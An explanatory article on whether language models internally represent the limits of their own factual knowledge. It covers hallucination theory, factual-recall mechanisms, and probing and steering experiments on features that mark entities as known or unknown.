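# Do Language Models Represent the Limits of Their Own Knowledge, and Could Those Limits Be Mapped?

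## What is a knowledge boundary, and what would count as a model representing it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next, and it generates text by drawing from those probabilities one fragment at a time. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's billions of weights until it predicts a very large body of text well, which produces a base model. Further training turns the base model into a chat model, which responds to questions as an assistant would.

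During training, a language model stores many facts in its weights. A chat model without web access can usually give Einstein's date of birth. Asked about a minor official or a little-read dissertation, it often gives an equally fluent but wrong answer. Researchers call a fluent answer a hallucination if it is false or has no basis in what the model learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion weights, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

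A model's knowledge boundary is the division between the questions it can answer correctly and reliably from its weights and the questions it cannot. The term describes performance. It leaves open whether anything in the model's internal computation marks the division, and so whether a model could in principle abstain, meaning decline to answer for lack of knowledge, in the right places. (A refusal to help with a harmful request is a different behavior.)

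### Measuring the boundary from outside

To place a question on one side of the boundary, a tester needs a score. Take a question q, write it in m different wordings, and draw n answers from the model for each wording. The score is the share of correct answers:

s(q) = (number of correct answers) / (m × n)

The tester then chooses a threshold τ and counts q as inside the boundary when s(q) is at least τ. Both choices matter, as an example can show. Suppose that Ilse Marn, an invented composer, came from Trieste, and that ten answers to each of four wordings turn out as follows.

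| Wording | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|
| In which city was Ilse Marn born? | 9 |
| Ilse Marn's birthplace is the city of … | 8 |
| Where does the composer Ilse Marn come from? | 5 |
| Marn, a native of … | 4 |

The score is 26/40, or 0.65, so the model counts as knowing where Marn was born if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8. A tester who used only the first two wordings would get 0.85 and place the question inside the knowledge boundary under either threshold, while one who used only the last two would get 0.45 and place it outside under either.

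A threshold for knowledge also has to allow for chance. A model with no information about a baseball player can guess the right sport a third of the time if the only options are baseball, basketball and football, but it would guess the player's birthday correctly only once in 365 tries. The same threshold can therefore be strict for birthdays and lax for a question with three possible answers.

*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an early formal definition that handles wording differently. It sets a threshold between 0.5 and 1 on the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and applies it to each wording separately. The knowledge is "prompt-agnostic" if the answer passes the threshold under every wording and "prompt-sensitive" if it passes under only some. If it passes under none, the question is unanswerable for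 that model. The paper counts a question as inside the boundary if the answer passes under at least one wording. On this generous rule, with a threshold of 0.8, the first row of the table is enough to put Marn's birthplace inside the boundary.

In experiments by Yin and colleagues, the 7-billion-weight model LLaMA2 answered 34% of a standard set of factual questions correctly when the tester picked one wording at random. It answered 55% when any of the available paraphrases could count, and 71% when an algorithm searched for the wording most likely to produce the right answer. For the much older GPT-2, the figures were 9%, 18% and 48%. Because such a search could leak the answer into the question, they also ran it on false facts, where a high success rate would indicate leakage. On one set of false statements, LLaMA2's rate rose only from 1.3% to 3.4%, which suggests that most of the extra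 correct answers reflected knowledge already in the model. Asking the model to judge whether statements were true worked badly. LLaMA2 accepted 18% of the true statements in one set and 30% of the made-up ones in another.

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, separates an outward boundary, which testers observe using the wordings they have tried, from a parametric boundary, which includes everything the weights could yield under some wording. One successful wording shows that a fact is in the weights, but even a hundred failures don't show that it is absent, because an untried wording might succeed. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) also treats the boundary as relative to task and domain, as well as to prompting. Behavioral testing can therefore only approximate the boundary, which is one reason to look for some trace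 of it inside the model.

### Why a base model answers when it has nothing to recall

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation for why a model trained on mostly true text would produce falsehoods about matters the text never covered. Pretraining scores a model by the probability it gives to real text, in which a date nearly always follows the words "her birthday is". A model that put all its probability on "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would score terribly. A model that fits the text well therefore has to put probability on dates, even for people it has no information about.

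The size of the resulting error depends on how many facts occur only once. If a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, 800 might concern people like Einstein, whose birthdays come up repeatedly, and 200 might concern people who appear a single time, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is then 20%. An estimator due to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the probability that the next birthday statement from the same source will concern someone the corpus has not mentioned. If a fifth of the statements concern people who appear only once, the source has clearly not run out of new people.

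Nothing links such a newcomer's name to a date, so a model that supplies one of the 365 possible dates has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The expected error rate over all birthday statements is then 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%. These errors all concern people the model never saw, so it could make every one of them even if it had memorized all 200 of the birthdays it saw once. The singletons are used to estimate how much is missing.

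Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For N training statements about arbitrary facts, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where 364 is the number of wrong answers per question in the birthday case. The third term is a correction for sample size, and for a corpus of 1,000 statements it is larger than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. With a hundred million statements it shrinks to about 1.5 percentage points, and a singleton rate of 20% forces an error rate of at least 18%, less δ. They also prove that a well-calibrated model can get down to about the singleton rate itself, so the bound is not far from the best achievable.

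The remaining term, δ, measures miscalibration. It considers all the statements to which the model gives more than a certain small probability, and is the difference between how often they occur in real text and how often they occur in the model's own output. A large δ would make the bound useless, but Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is above zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its training score. Pretraining should find such a simple improvement. OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this prediction, since calibration was good after pretraining and worse after reinforcement learning.

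The argument covers only arbitrary facts, which can be learned only by observation. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes these from systematic facts, such as sums, whose truth follows from a rule that a model might learn. It also cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which hallucination rose with the share of novel facts in training, as the theory predicts. The argument does not explain every hallucination of an arbitrary fact, however. In an earlier version of it, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala observed that titles of published articles tend to appear many times across a corpus. There is therefore no purely statistical reason for a model to invent references, and the invented references that users complain about need some other explanation.

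The theorem also applies only to models that stay calibrated. A system that answered from a lookup table and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Chat models could also say "I don't know" more often, but the usual tests give developers little incentive to train them to. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine award nothing for "I don't know", so any guess with a nonzero chance of success raises the expected score. They propose stating a confidence target t with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so an answer with probability p of being right scores p − 9(1 − p) on average. This beats the zero for abstaining only when p is above 0.9. To score well under that rule, a model needs something in its computation that tracks p.

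There is some reason to expect a trace of this boundary inside the model. In the idealized birthday case, a calibrated model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for a stranger but puts nearly all of it on one date for Einstein. Since the outputs differ, the computation that produces them must differ at some earlier point. The three different dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for one man look like samples from a similarly broad distribution, though three samples from a chat model are weak evidence. The theory does not establish where in the network the difference arises or whether it takes any compact form.

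### How a model recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state (or activation), and it revises these lists in a series of layers. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 that appears in much of this research, has 48 layers. Within a layer, two components add to each hidden state:

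new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final token's hidden state alone. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates the consequence with the prompt "New Orleans is in". For the model to continue with "Louisiana", the information it has stored about New Orleans must reach the position of the word "in".

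Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced which hidden states in GPT-2 XL carry the information it uses to recall a fact. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which it predicts "Seattle". They then added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring one hidden state at a time to its original value. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points on average. Most of the effect at that position came from MLPs (up to 6.6 points) and little from attention (1.6). Attention mattered more near the end of the prompt.

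In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues blocked the flow of information between tokens in GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to see when it mattered. Their results, with those of Meng and colleagues, suggest that factual recall happens in three steps.

1. Early layers enrich the subject. By the last token of a name, MLPs have added many associated attributes to the hidden state. When Geva and colleagues translated GPT-J's hidden state for "Joe Montana" into vocabulary, the top words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", although the prompt need not have mentioned sport.
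2. Attention carries information to the last token. What the question asks for (the relation, such as "is owned by") arrives first and the subject's attributes follow. Blocking the flow from the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.
3. Upper layers extract the attribute that fits the relation. Attention units often do this work themselves, so this step overlaps with the one before; Geva and colleagues observed it in about 70% of predictions.

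In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda studied in more detail how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. The first two layers gather the pieces of the name onto its last token. MLPs in the next five layers look up the athlete, and by layer 6 a simple linear classifier can read the sport from the hidden state with about 90% accuracy. It does nearly as well when the model has seen only the name. So the lookup starts before any question is asked, and a sign that there is little to look up could appear just as early. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found signals at the name's last token that separate known from unknown names.

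The three steps simplify what happens. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer. Recall also differs between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that blocking early MLPs damaged recall in the GPT and LLaMA families, while early attention layers also proved important in the Qwen family. Geva and colleagues analyzed only prompts that the model completed correctly, and the Google DeepMind team likewise selected athletes for whom the model favored the right sport. This is a more serious gap for understanding the limits of knowledge, because their results describe only successful recall, and only in small models. Separate study was needed to learn what the same components do when the subject is unfamiliar to the model.

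### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

A hidden state with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Interpretability research studies what goes on inside neural networks, and much of it assumes that a property such as "plays basketball" corresponds to a direction in this space. Under this assumption, the further a hidden state lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. Researchers call a direction a feature when it seems to stand for one property or concept. The assumption has been useful, but the survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) collects objections to it, including that one concept may have several representations in the same model.

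A probe is the simplest way to look for a direction. Researchers collect hidden states for a set of questions, label each one by, for example, whether the model answered correctly, and train a small classifier to predict the label. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe's only input is the hidden state, so any success must come from information there. The 2024 survey of knowledge boundaries lists several studies that used probes this way to predict factual accuracy.

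A common measure of a detector's success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three questions that the model answered correctly, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that it got wrong. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a developer can have a probe with an excellent AUROC and still not know which score should trigger an "I don't know".

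Probes find only what their labels describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a separate network that rewrites each hidden state x as a sum of features from a dictionary much larger than the number of dimensions, with only a few features active at a time. For one common type, which Ferrando and colleagues used, training minimizes

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the hidden state and its rewritten version. In the second part, a(x) lists how strongly each feature is active, and ‖a(x)‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. The constant λ sets the penalty for each active feature. A larger λ yields descriptions that use fewer features and leave out more of the original. After training, researchers look at the texts that activate a given feature and try to work out what it stands for. The objective doesn't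 require features to match human concepts, although many appear to.

Probes and SAEs both describe hidden states without touching them. Steering intervenes. Researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction d to the hidden state as the model runs,

x_new = x + αd

and observe how the output changes. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. They can also remove the feature by deleting whatever part of the hidden state lies along d. If the behavior then changes in the way the supposed meaning of the feature predicts, the feature probably has some causal role.

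### Three claims and four tests

There are three separate claims to consider about a language model's knowledge limits. The first, that the model has limits, is beyond dispute. The second is that its hidden states carry information about those limits. This is an empirical claim, and it could be true of a model that hallucinates constantly. The third is that the model uses this information when it answers or abstains. Similarly, a bridge has a maximum load, and strain in its steel carries information about how close the current load is to that maximum. This information would start to affect traffic if someone connected a strain gauge to a barrier across the road.

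People confuse the three partly because "represent" has several meanings. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) found three notions of representation among philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. On the loosest, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter notion requires that the information bear on the system's goals or be in a format the rest of the system could use, and the strictest requires that the system actually use it. In their example of the wrong format, the retina's signals contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain must do much more processing to extract it.

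The distinction explains why researchers prefer linear probes. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and so can the model's next layer, so if the probe can recover a property, the next layer could too. A large nonlinear classifier might succeed by doing the hard processing itself. But even a perfect linear probe shows only that the information is available. As Baker and colleagues point out, a state can hold relevant information in an easily decodable form without affecting behavior.

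Philosophers have proposed a further condition, the third in this list. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases three criteria from a 2023 paper by Harding: the activations carry information about a property, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) contains an objection to the third criterion, that misrepresentation adds nothing to an explanation and so a test for representation shouldn't require it. Whether or not that objection holds in general, the possibility of error matters for knowledge boundaries. An internal signal may mark a question as answerable when the model can't answer it, and those errors are the cases in which a model with a working signal would still hallucinate.

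A signal should pass four tests to show that a model represents its own knowledge boundary in a sense strong enough to be useful.

- Read-out: a simple probe can tell from the hidden states whether the model will be able to answer, on questions that played no part in the probe's training.
- Transfer: the same signal works for other subjects and other kinds of question.
- Intervention: strengthening, weakening or removing the signal changes whether the model answers or abstains.
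- Specificity: the signal follows knowledge itself when knowledge and its usual companions diverge.

These four tests overlap with the standards that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief-like representation in a language model, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use. Herrmann and Levinstein are concerned with whether a model internally tags statements as true or false. A model might have such a tag without having one for "I can answer this", or the reverse. They treat their standards as matters of degree, and the four tests are also matters of degree, so a signal that transfers from athletes to songs but fails on chemistry has passed in part.

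Steering a model in an intervention test cannot add a missing fact to its weights. If a signal for "known" is real, adding it on a question about an invented person should therefore make the model fabricate an answer instead of abstaining. An experimenter also has to compare the result with the effect of random directions of the same strength, since strong enough steering in any direction can disrupt a model's output.

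Specificity is the hardest test to pass because many things correlate with knowledge, most obviously the fame of the subject. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about famous people and 10% of questions about obscure people, and that a test set contains equal numbers of each. A detector that registered only fame would reach an AUROC of 0.90 on that set, but it would do no better than chance within either group. A study that reports only the overall AUROC therefore does not show whether a detector registers knowledge or fame. Comparing questions whose subjects are equally well known addresses this problem.

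Labels of what a model knows can also be wrong, because a model can guess correctly. The Google DeepMind team noted that if Pythia had guessed at random among three sports for a thousand athletes it did not know, about 333 of them would have been labeled as known. To reduce such errors, the team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

Even within a single subject, a signal may track whether the model has a strong association to recall rather than whether its answer is correct. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often occurs near "Chicago" in training text. A model that relies on this association will answer "Chicago" both when asked where Obama studied and when asked where he was born. The paper counts the first answer as correct, but the second is wrong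 because Obama was born in Honolulu. Since the name is familiar and the association is strong in both cases, a signal that registers only the association would mark both answers as known.

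## Do models contain features that mark an entity as known or unknown?

The 2023 studies of factual recall looked at facts the model got right. In November 2024, Ferrando and colleagues studied what happens when a model is given a name about which it can recall little or nothing. They searched sparse autoencoder dictionaries for features that activate on familiar names but not unfamiliar ones, or the reverse. They found both kinds, and steering a chat model with one of them made it abstain from answering. The work, published at ICLR 2025, was the first evidence on knowledge limits at the level of individual features.

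### Sorting entities by what a model can recall

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a free database of structured facts. Each type has its own attributes. A player has a birthplace, a birth date and a list of teams, while a film has a director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast. They gave sentences to complete, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", to the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two open Google models with about 2 and 9 billion weights. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They later repeated the main analyses on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

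These labels are coarser than a knowledge boundary, which divides questions, because each label covers every question about an entity. A film counts as known even if the model gets only two of its six attributes right, while a player needs two out of three. Lucky guesses also count as correct answers. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge such errors and say they wanted a reasonable division of entities, not a perfect one.

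Discarding the middle cases matters more, because it makes known and unknown entities easier to tell apart. Suppose a model gets no attributes right for 400 films, one for 300 and two or more for another 300. The study would score a feature only on the first and last groups, 700 films in all. A developer would probably most want a signal for the middle 300, about which the model knows a little, but a signal is probably also hardest to find there.

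*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measured how activity spreads across the hidden units of four Polish Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights, when they read questions about well-known and invented people and places. The measure separated the two groups almost perfectly even in the smallest model. Yet under strict grading, that model gave fully correct answers about none of 42 well-known athletes, and the largest did so for 19. Under a softer rubric that required only key facts, the counts were 6 and 33. Near-perfect separation of two extreme groups therefore doesn't show that a signal tracks which questions a model can answer. The same caution applies to the work of Ferrando and colleagues, although their contrast was harder than the one between real and invented names.

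### Choosing a feature that works for every type

Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 models. For each feature they recorded whether it fired, meaning that its activation was above zero, at the last token of each entity's name. A feature's separation score for known entities is

s_known = (share of known entities on which it fires) − (share of unknown entities on which it fires)

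If a feature fires on 8 of 10 known players and 1 of 10 unknown players, its score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. For a feature that marks unknown entities, the score is the unknown rate minus the known rate. A score of 1 means the feature separates the two groups perfectly, and 0 means it fires equally often on both. If a detector uses only whether the feature is on or off, a score of s corresponds to an AUROC of (1 + s)/2, so 0.7 corresponds to 0.85.

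A feature that scores high on players alone might represent basketball fame. To find a general feature, Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types and chose the top one. They also excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text, because these were unlikely to be specific to entities. Three invented features illustrate the rule.

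| Feature | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest | Fires on random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.6% |
| C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 5% |

The rule rejects C because C fires too often on ordinary text. It then picks B over A, even though A has the better average, because A barely distinguishes known songs from unknown ones.

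In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores of the best features rose through the early layers, peaked at around layer 9 and then leveled off. Features that worked for all four entity types were also concentrated in the middle layers, and the same held in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The highest-scoring known-entity feature in the 2B model activates on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The highest-scoring unknown-entity feature activates on "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan", so a single extra letter can be enough to activate it.

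Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using 800 entities from the original held-out set. The known-entity feature reached an AUROC of 0.87 and the unknown-entity feature reached 0.75. Both are well above chance, but 0.75 is not impressive given that the middle cases had already been removed.

A second check used 283 songs released after August 2024, which the models should not have seen in training. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature fired on 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% in the 9B model, and 76% and 13% in Llama. The unknown-entity feature fired more often than the known-entity feature in all three models, as expected, but it missed between 24% and 47% of the titles. Some misses may be reasonable, since a new song can share its title with something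 older.

Ferrando and colleagues also considered whether the features might register only how surprising a token is, since the tokens in an unfamiliar name are hard to predict. Over a large sample of web text, the features' activations had almost no correlation with token probability: 0.067 for the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B and zero to three decimal places for the unknown-entity feature. This check is much more convincing for the unknown-entity feature. The known-entity feature fires on only 0.6% of tokens, so it can't correlate strongly with anything measured over all tokens. If it simply switched on and off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens where it fires are nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest.

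The worst-case rule guarantees generality only across the four types it includes, all of which were named things from one database. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 features for a related property, whether a question is answerable, on a range of datasets. The features transferred inconsistently from one dataset to another. Linear probes beat the features within a dataset, but their performance also varied a lot outside it.

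### Steering a chat model into abstaining

To test whether the features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues switched to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. They steered the model at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that follow the question and close the user's turn. They counted an answer as an abstention if it contained any of a set of stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information.

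Without steering, the model abstained on some of the questions. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention to nearly 100% for all four types. The same steering made the model decline to give LeBron James's birthplace, which it otherwise correctly gave as Akron, Ohio. Steering with ten random features at the same layer and strength served as a control.

Steering with the known-entity feature had a weaker effect and reduced abstention only slightly, but it could make the model fabricate an answer. When asked for the birth date of Wilson Brown, a made-up player, the unmodified model abstained, while the steered model described a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. We would expect this result if the feature represents familiarity.

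They then tried the opposite intervention and removed the unknown-entity direction from the model altogether. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and each row of a weight matrix W is something that a component can write into the hidden state, the edit is

W_new = W − (W d)dᵀ

This edit subtracts from each row its component along d. Once every matrix that writes to the hidden states has been edited this way, no part of the model can write along that direction. Abstention fell sharply. Removing the direction is better evidence than steering that abstention depends on it, because removal doesn't require an unnaturally large push. But removal acts at every layer and every token, including those of the answer, so it doesn't show that abstention depends specifically on the feature's activity at the name.

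The steering experiments used a multiplier α between 400 and 550, about twice the usual length of the whole hidden state at those layers, so the added vector outweighed everything the model had computed at that token. In one example from the paper, Gemma 2 2B was asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born. It answered Berlin at α = 0, abstained at 200, asked for the correct spelling of the name at 700, and no longer gave a sensible reply by 1,100.

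Che and Li measured how far steering pushes the feature outside its normal range. On 400 new questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity feature had a median value of about 5 at the name and never exceeded 32. Steering at the lower end of the published range pushed it to about 118. They confirmed that the published method has a strong effect, raising abstention from 33% to 79%. The original phrase matching gave 92% for the same answers, so it overcounts somewhat. They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name.

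| Value of the unknown-entity feature at the name | Abstention on 400 questions |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 37.0% |
| Set to 15.5, high but within the natural range | 38.5% |
| Set to about 118, as in the published steering | 49.0% |

The rise of 1.5 points in the middle row is within the margin of error. Even the extreme value added only 12 points, compared with 46 when the push also covered the later tokens. This suggests that much of the original effect came from the tokens just before the answer, where a large push may trigger abstention regardless of how the model represented the name.

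Che and Li also swapped feature values within 148 matched pairs of questions, each pairing a question about a known entity with one about an unknown entity. The model abstained on 30% of the known-entity questions and 58% of the unknown-entity questions. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown-entity question to the known-entity one closed 12% of that gap, and copying in the other direction closed 7%. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. The samples were small, and the 95% interval for the 12% figure runs from −10% to 34%, which is consistent with a modest role for the feature but not a dominant one.

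Gemma still seems to use information about familiarity at the entity's name, of which the published feature captures a small part. Che and Li built another direction by subtracting the average hidden state for unknown entities from the average for known ones. Giving unknown entities the values that known ones normally have along this direction removed 61% of the gap in abstention, but the reverse swap produced only 27% of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known entities the values of unknown ones produced 89% of the gap, but the reverse swap removed only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information.

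### Do the effects survive in larger models?

Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2B model. In Llama, steering with the known-entity feature did not reduce abstention. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino (2026) repeated the search in Qwen3.6-27B and again found a feature in the middle layers that separated known from unknown entities. Its AUROC was 0.81, not statistically different from a simple probe's. Steering with it did not improve the model's choices about when to abstain. Switching off 200 features at once raised the share of wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced the share of correct ones from 8% to zero.

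Size alone can't explain these failures. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered the chat model Gemma-4-12B on Polish questions about athletes, using a direction computed by averaging over many examples. Steering toward "unfamiliar" raised abstention on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering toward "familiar" cut abstention on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Random directions of equal strength never produced an abstention and mostly garbled the text. The experiment covered only 42 athletes in each group and steered at every token, so it shares some of the original's weaknesses. But it shows a strong effect in both directions in a model six times the size of Gemma 2 2B. A likelier explanation for the failures is that a single dictionary feature captures less of the model's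 familiarity signal than an average over many examples does.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction separated real from fake entities without error from layer 5 onward, but it had little effect on behavior, and steering with it made fabrication worse. The paper attributes this to the model's output stage, where a mechanism that copies the entity's name overwhelms the weaker signal about whether the entity is real. The paper found this gap between detection and control in four models with 1 to 9 billion weights.

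### A base-model signal in a chat model

Ferrando and colleagues were surprised that a direction taken from the base model had a special influence on abstention in the chat model, both when they added it and when they removed it from the weights. The direction came from the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which learned their dictionaries from the base model's hidden states on pretraining text. Abstention is largely a product of later training, and Google's technical report on Gemma 2 mentions training examples that encourage the model to decline in order to reduce hallucination. The result suggests that this later training did not build a detector of unknown entities from scratch, because there would then be no reason for a direction from the base model to have this influence.

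Their explanation is that pretraining had already produced the signal and chat training repurposed it. This is plausible, since a base model that predicts birthdays well must already process a stranger's name differently from Einstein's. Training the model to say "I don't know" about obscure subjects then only needs to connect the existing signal to that response.

Brzezinka's results also show that a model can have such a signal without abstaining. In the largest chat models of the Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 families, a probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93, but none of the three abstained in 1,600 answers. Gemma-4-12B did abstain, declining 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for real cities. Brzezinka attributes the difference to a policy of caution about biographies, in addition to the familiarity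 signal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* found the same gap between detecting fake entities and controlling behavior in base models, which have not had chat training.

The argument's weak point is its reliance on interventions far stronger or broader than anything the feature does naturally. Che and Li's swaps of natural values achieved little, so chat training probably did not connect abstention to this one feature. There is better evidence that the training drew on some broader familiarity signal from pretraining.

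### Attention to the name

Ferrando and colleagues also studied how the features affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, as in the earlier models, attention heads carry an entity's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt. When the prompt named the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20, promoted words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". Both heads attended more strongly to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones.

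Steering with the unknown-entity feature at the name's last token reduced attention to the name, even for entities the model knew, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. To test whether these changes were just a side effect of disturbing the model, Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature with ten random ones at the same strength. For the Gemma models, that strength was a quarter or less of the strength used to produce abstention. The table gives the number of random features that each entity feature significantly beat.

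| Model | Known-entity feature raises attention | Unknown-entity feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The failure in the 9B model applies to its top unknown-entity feature. The second-ranked one beat 9 of 10.

Less attention to a name should mean that fewer attributes reach the end of the prompt, so the features might regulate recall. Che and Li tested one consequence of this in Gemma 2 2B, which answers more accurately when a question uses an entity's common name instead of a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" instead of "BFP4F". Over 500 pairs, the difference was 11.2 percentage points. Copying the entire hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 of those points, whereas copying only the known-entity feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points.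 The hidden state at that token therefore contains the information that makes the common name easier to answer about, but this feature doesn't carry it.

### Asking the model directly

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the models directly, with questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." They measured the logit margin, the difference between the model's output scores for "Yes" and "No". Without steering, the margin favored "Yes" even for unknown entities, those for which the model had got every attribute wrong. Steering with the unknown-entity feature lowered the margin for known entities, and steering with the known-entity feature raised it a little for unknown ones. Results were similar in Gemma 2 9B. The features thus had some influence on what the models reported about their knowledge.

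### A separate feature for uncertainty

A model can recognize an entity and still answer a question about it incorrectly, such as who wrote the screenplay of a film, so Ferrando and colleagues ran a second search for features that separate correct answers from wrong ones. They used chat models, dropped every question on which the model abstained, and read the hidden state at a token after the question, just before the answer begins. They ranked features by the t-statistic, which is the difference between a feature's average activation on correct and on wrong answers, divided by the uncertainty in that difference. As before, they chose the feature whose worst score across entity types was the best.

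The best feature, from Gemma 2B (an 18-layer model from the generation before Gemma 2), predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. This result excludes questions about players because the model abstained on nearly all of them. Gemma 2 9B contained features with a similar pattern.

In ordinary text, this feature fires on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation or a patient whose condition the authorities have not disclosed. This makes the feature easy to interpret, but the information in those passages is missing from the news report or from everyone's knowledge, not specifically from the model's weights. The feature may represent the unknown in general and also happen to activate when the model has little to recall. The questions also mixed known and unknown entities, so part of the 0.73 could come from familiarity with the subject rather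 than anything about the particular question.

### What "self-knowledge" means here

Ferrando and colleagues describe the features they found as a possible form of self-knowledge, by which they mean internal representations of a model's own capabilities. They add that this doesn't imply other forms of self-knowledge and may be specific to factual recall. The experiments don't test whether a model can judge its own reasoning or its skill at arithmetic, for instance. The evidence supports the cautious wording in the paper's abstract, "suggests that models might have self-knowledge", rather than the stronger wording in the conference's web listing, "shows that models can have self-knowledge".

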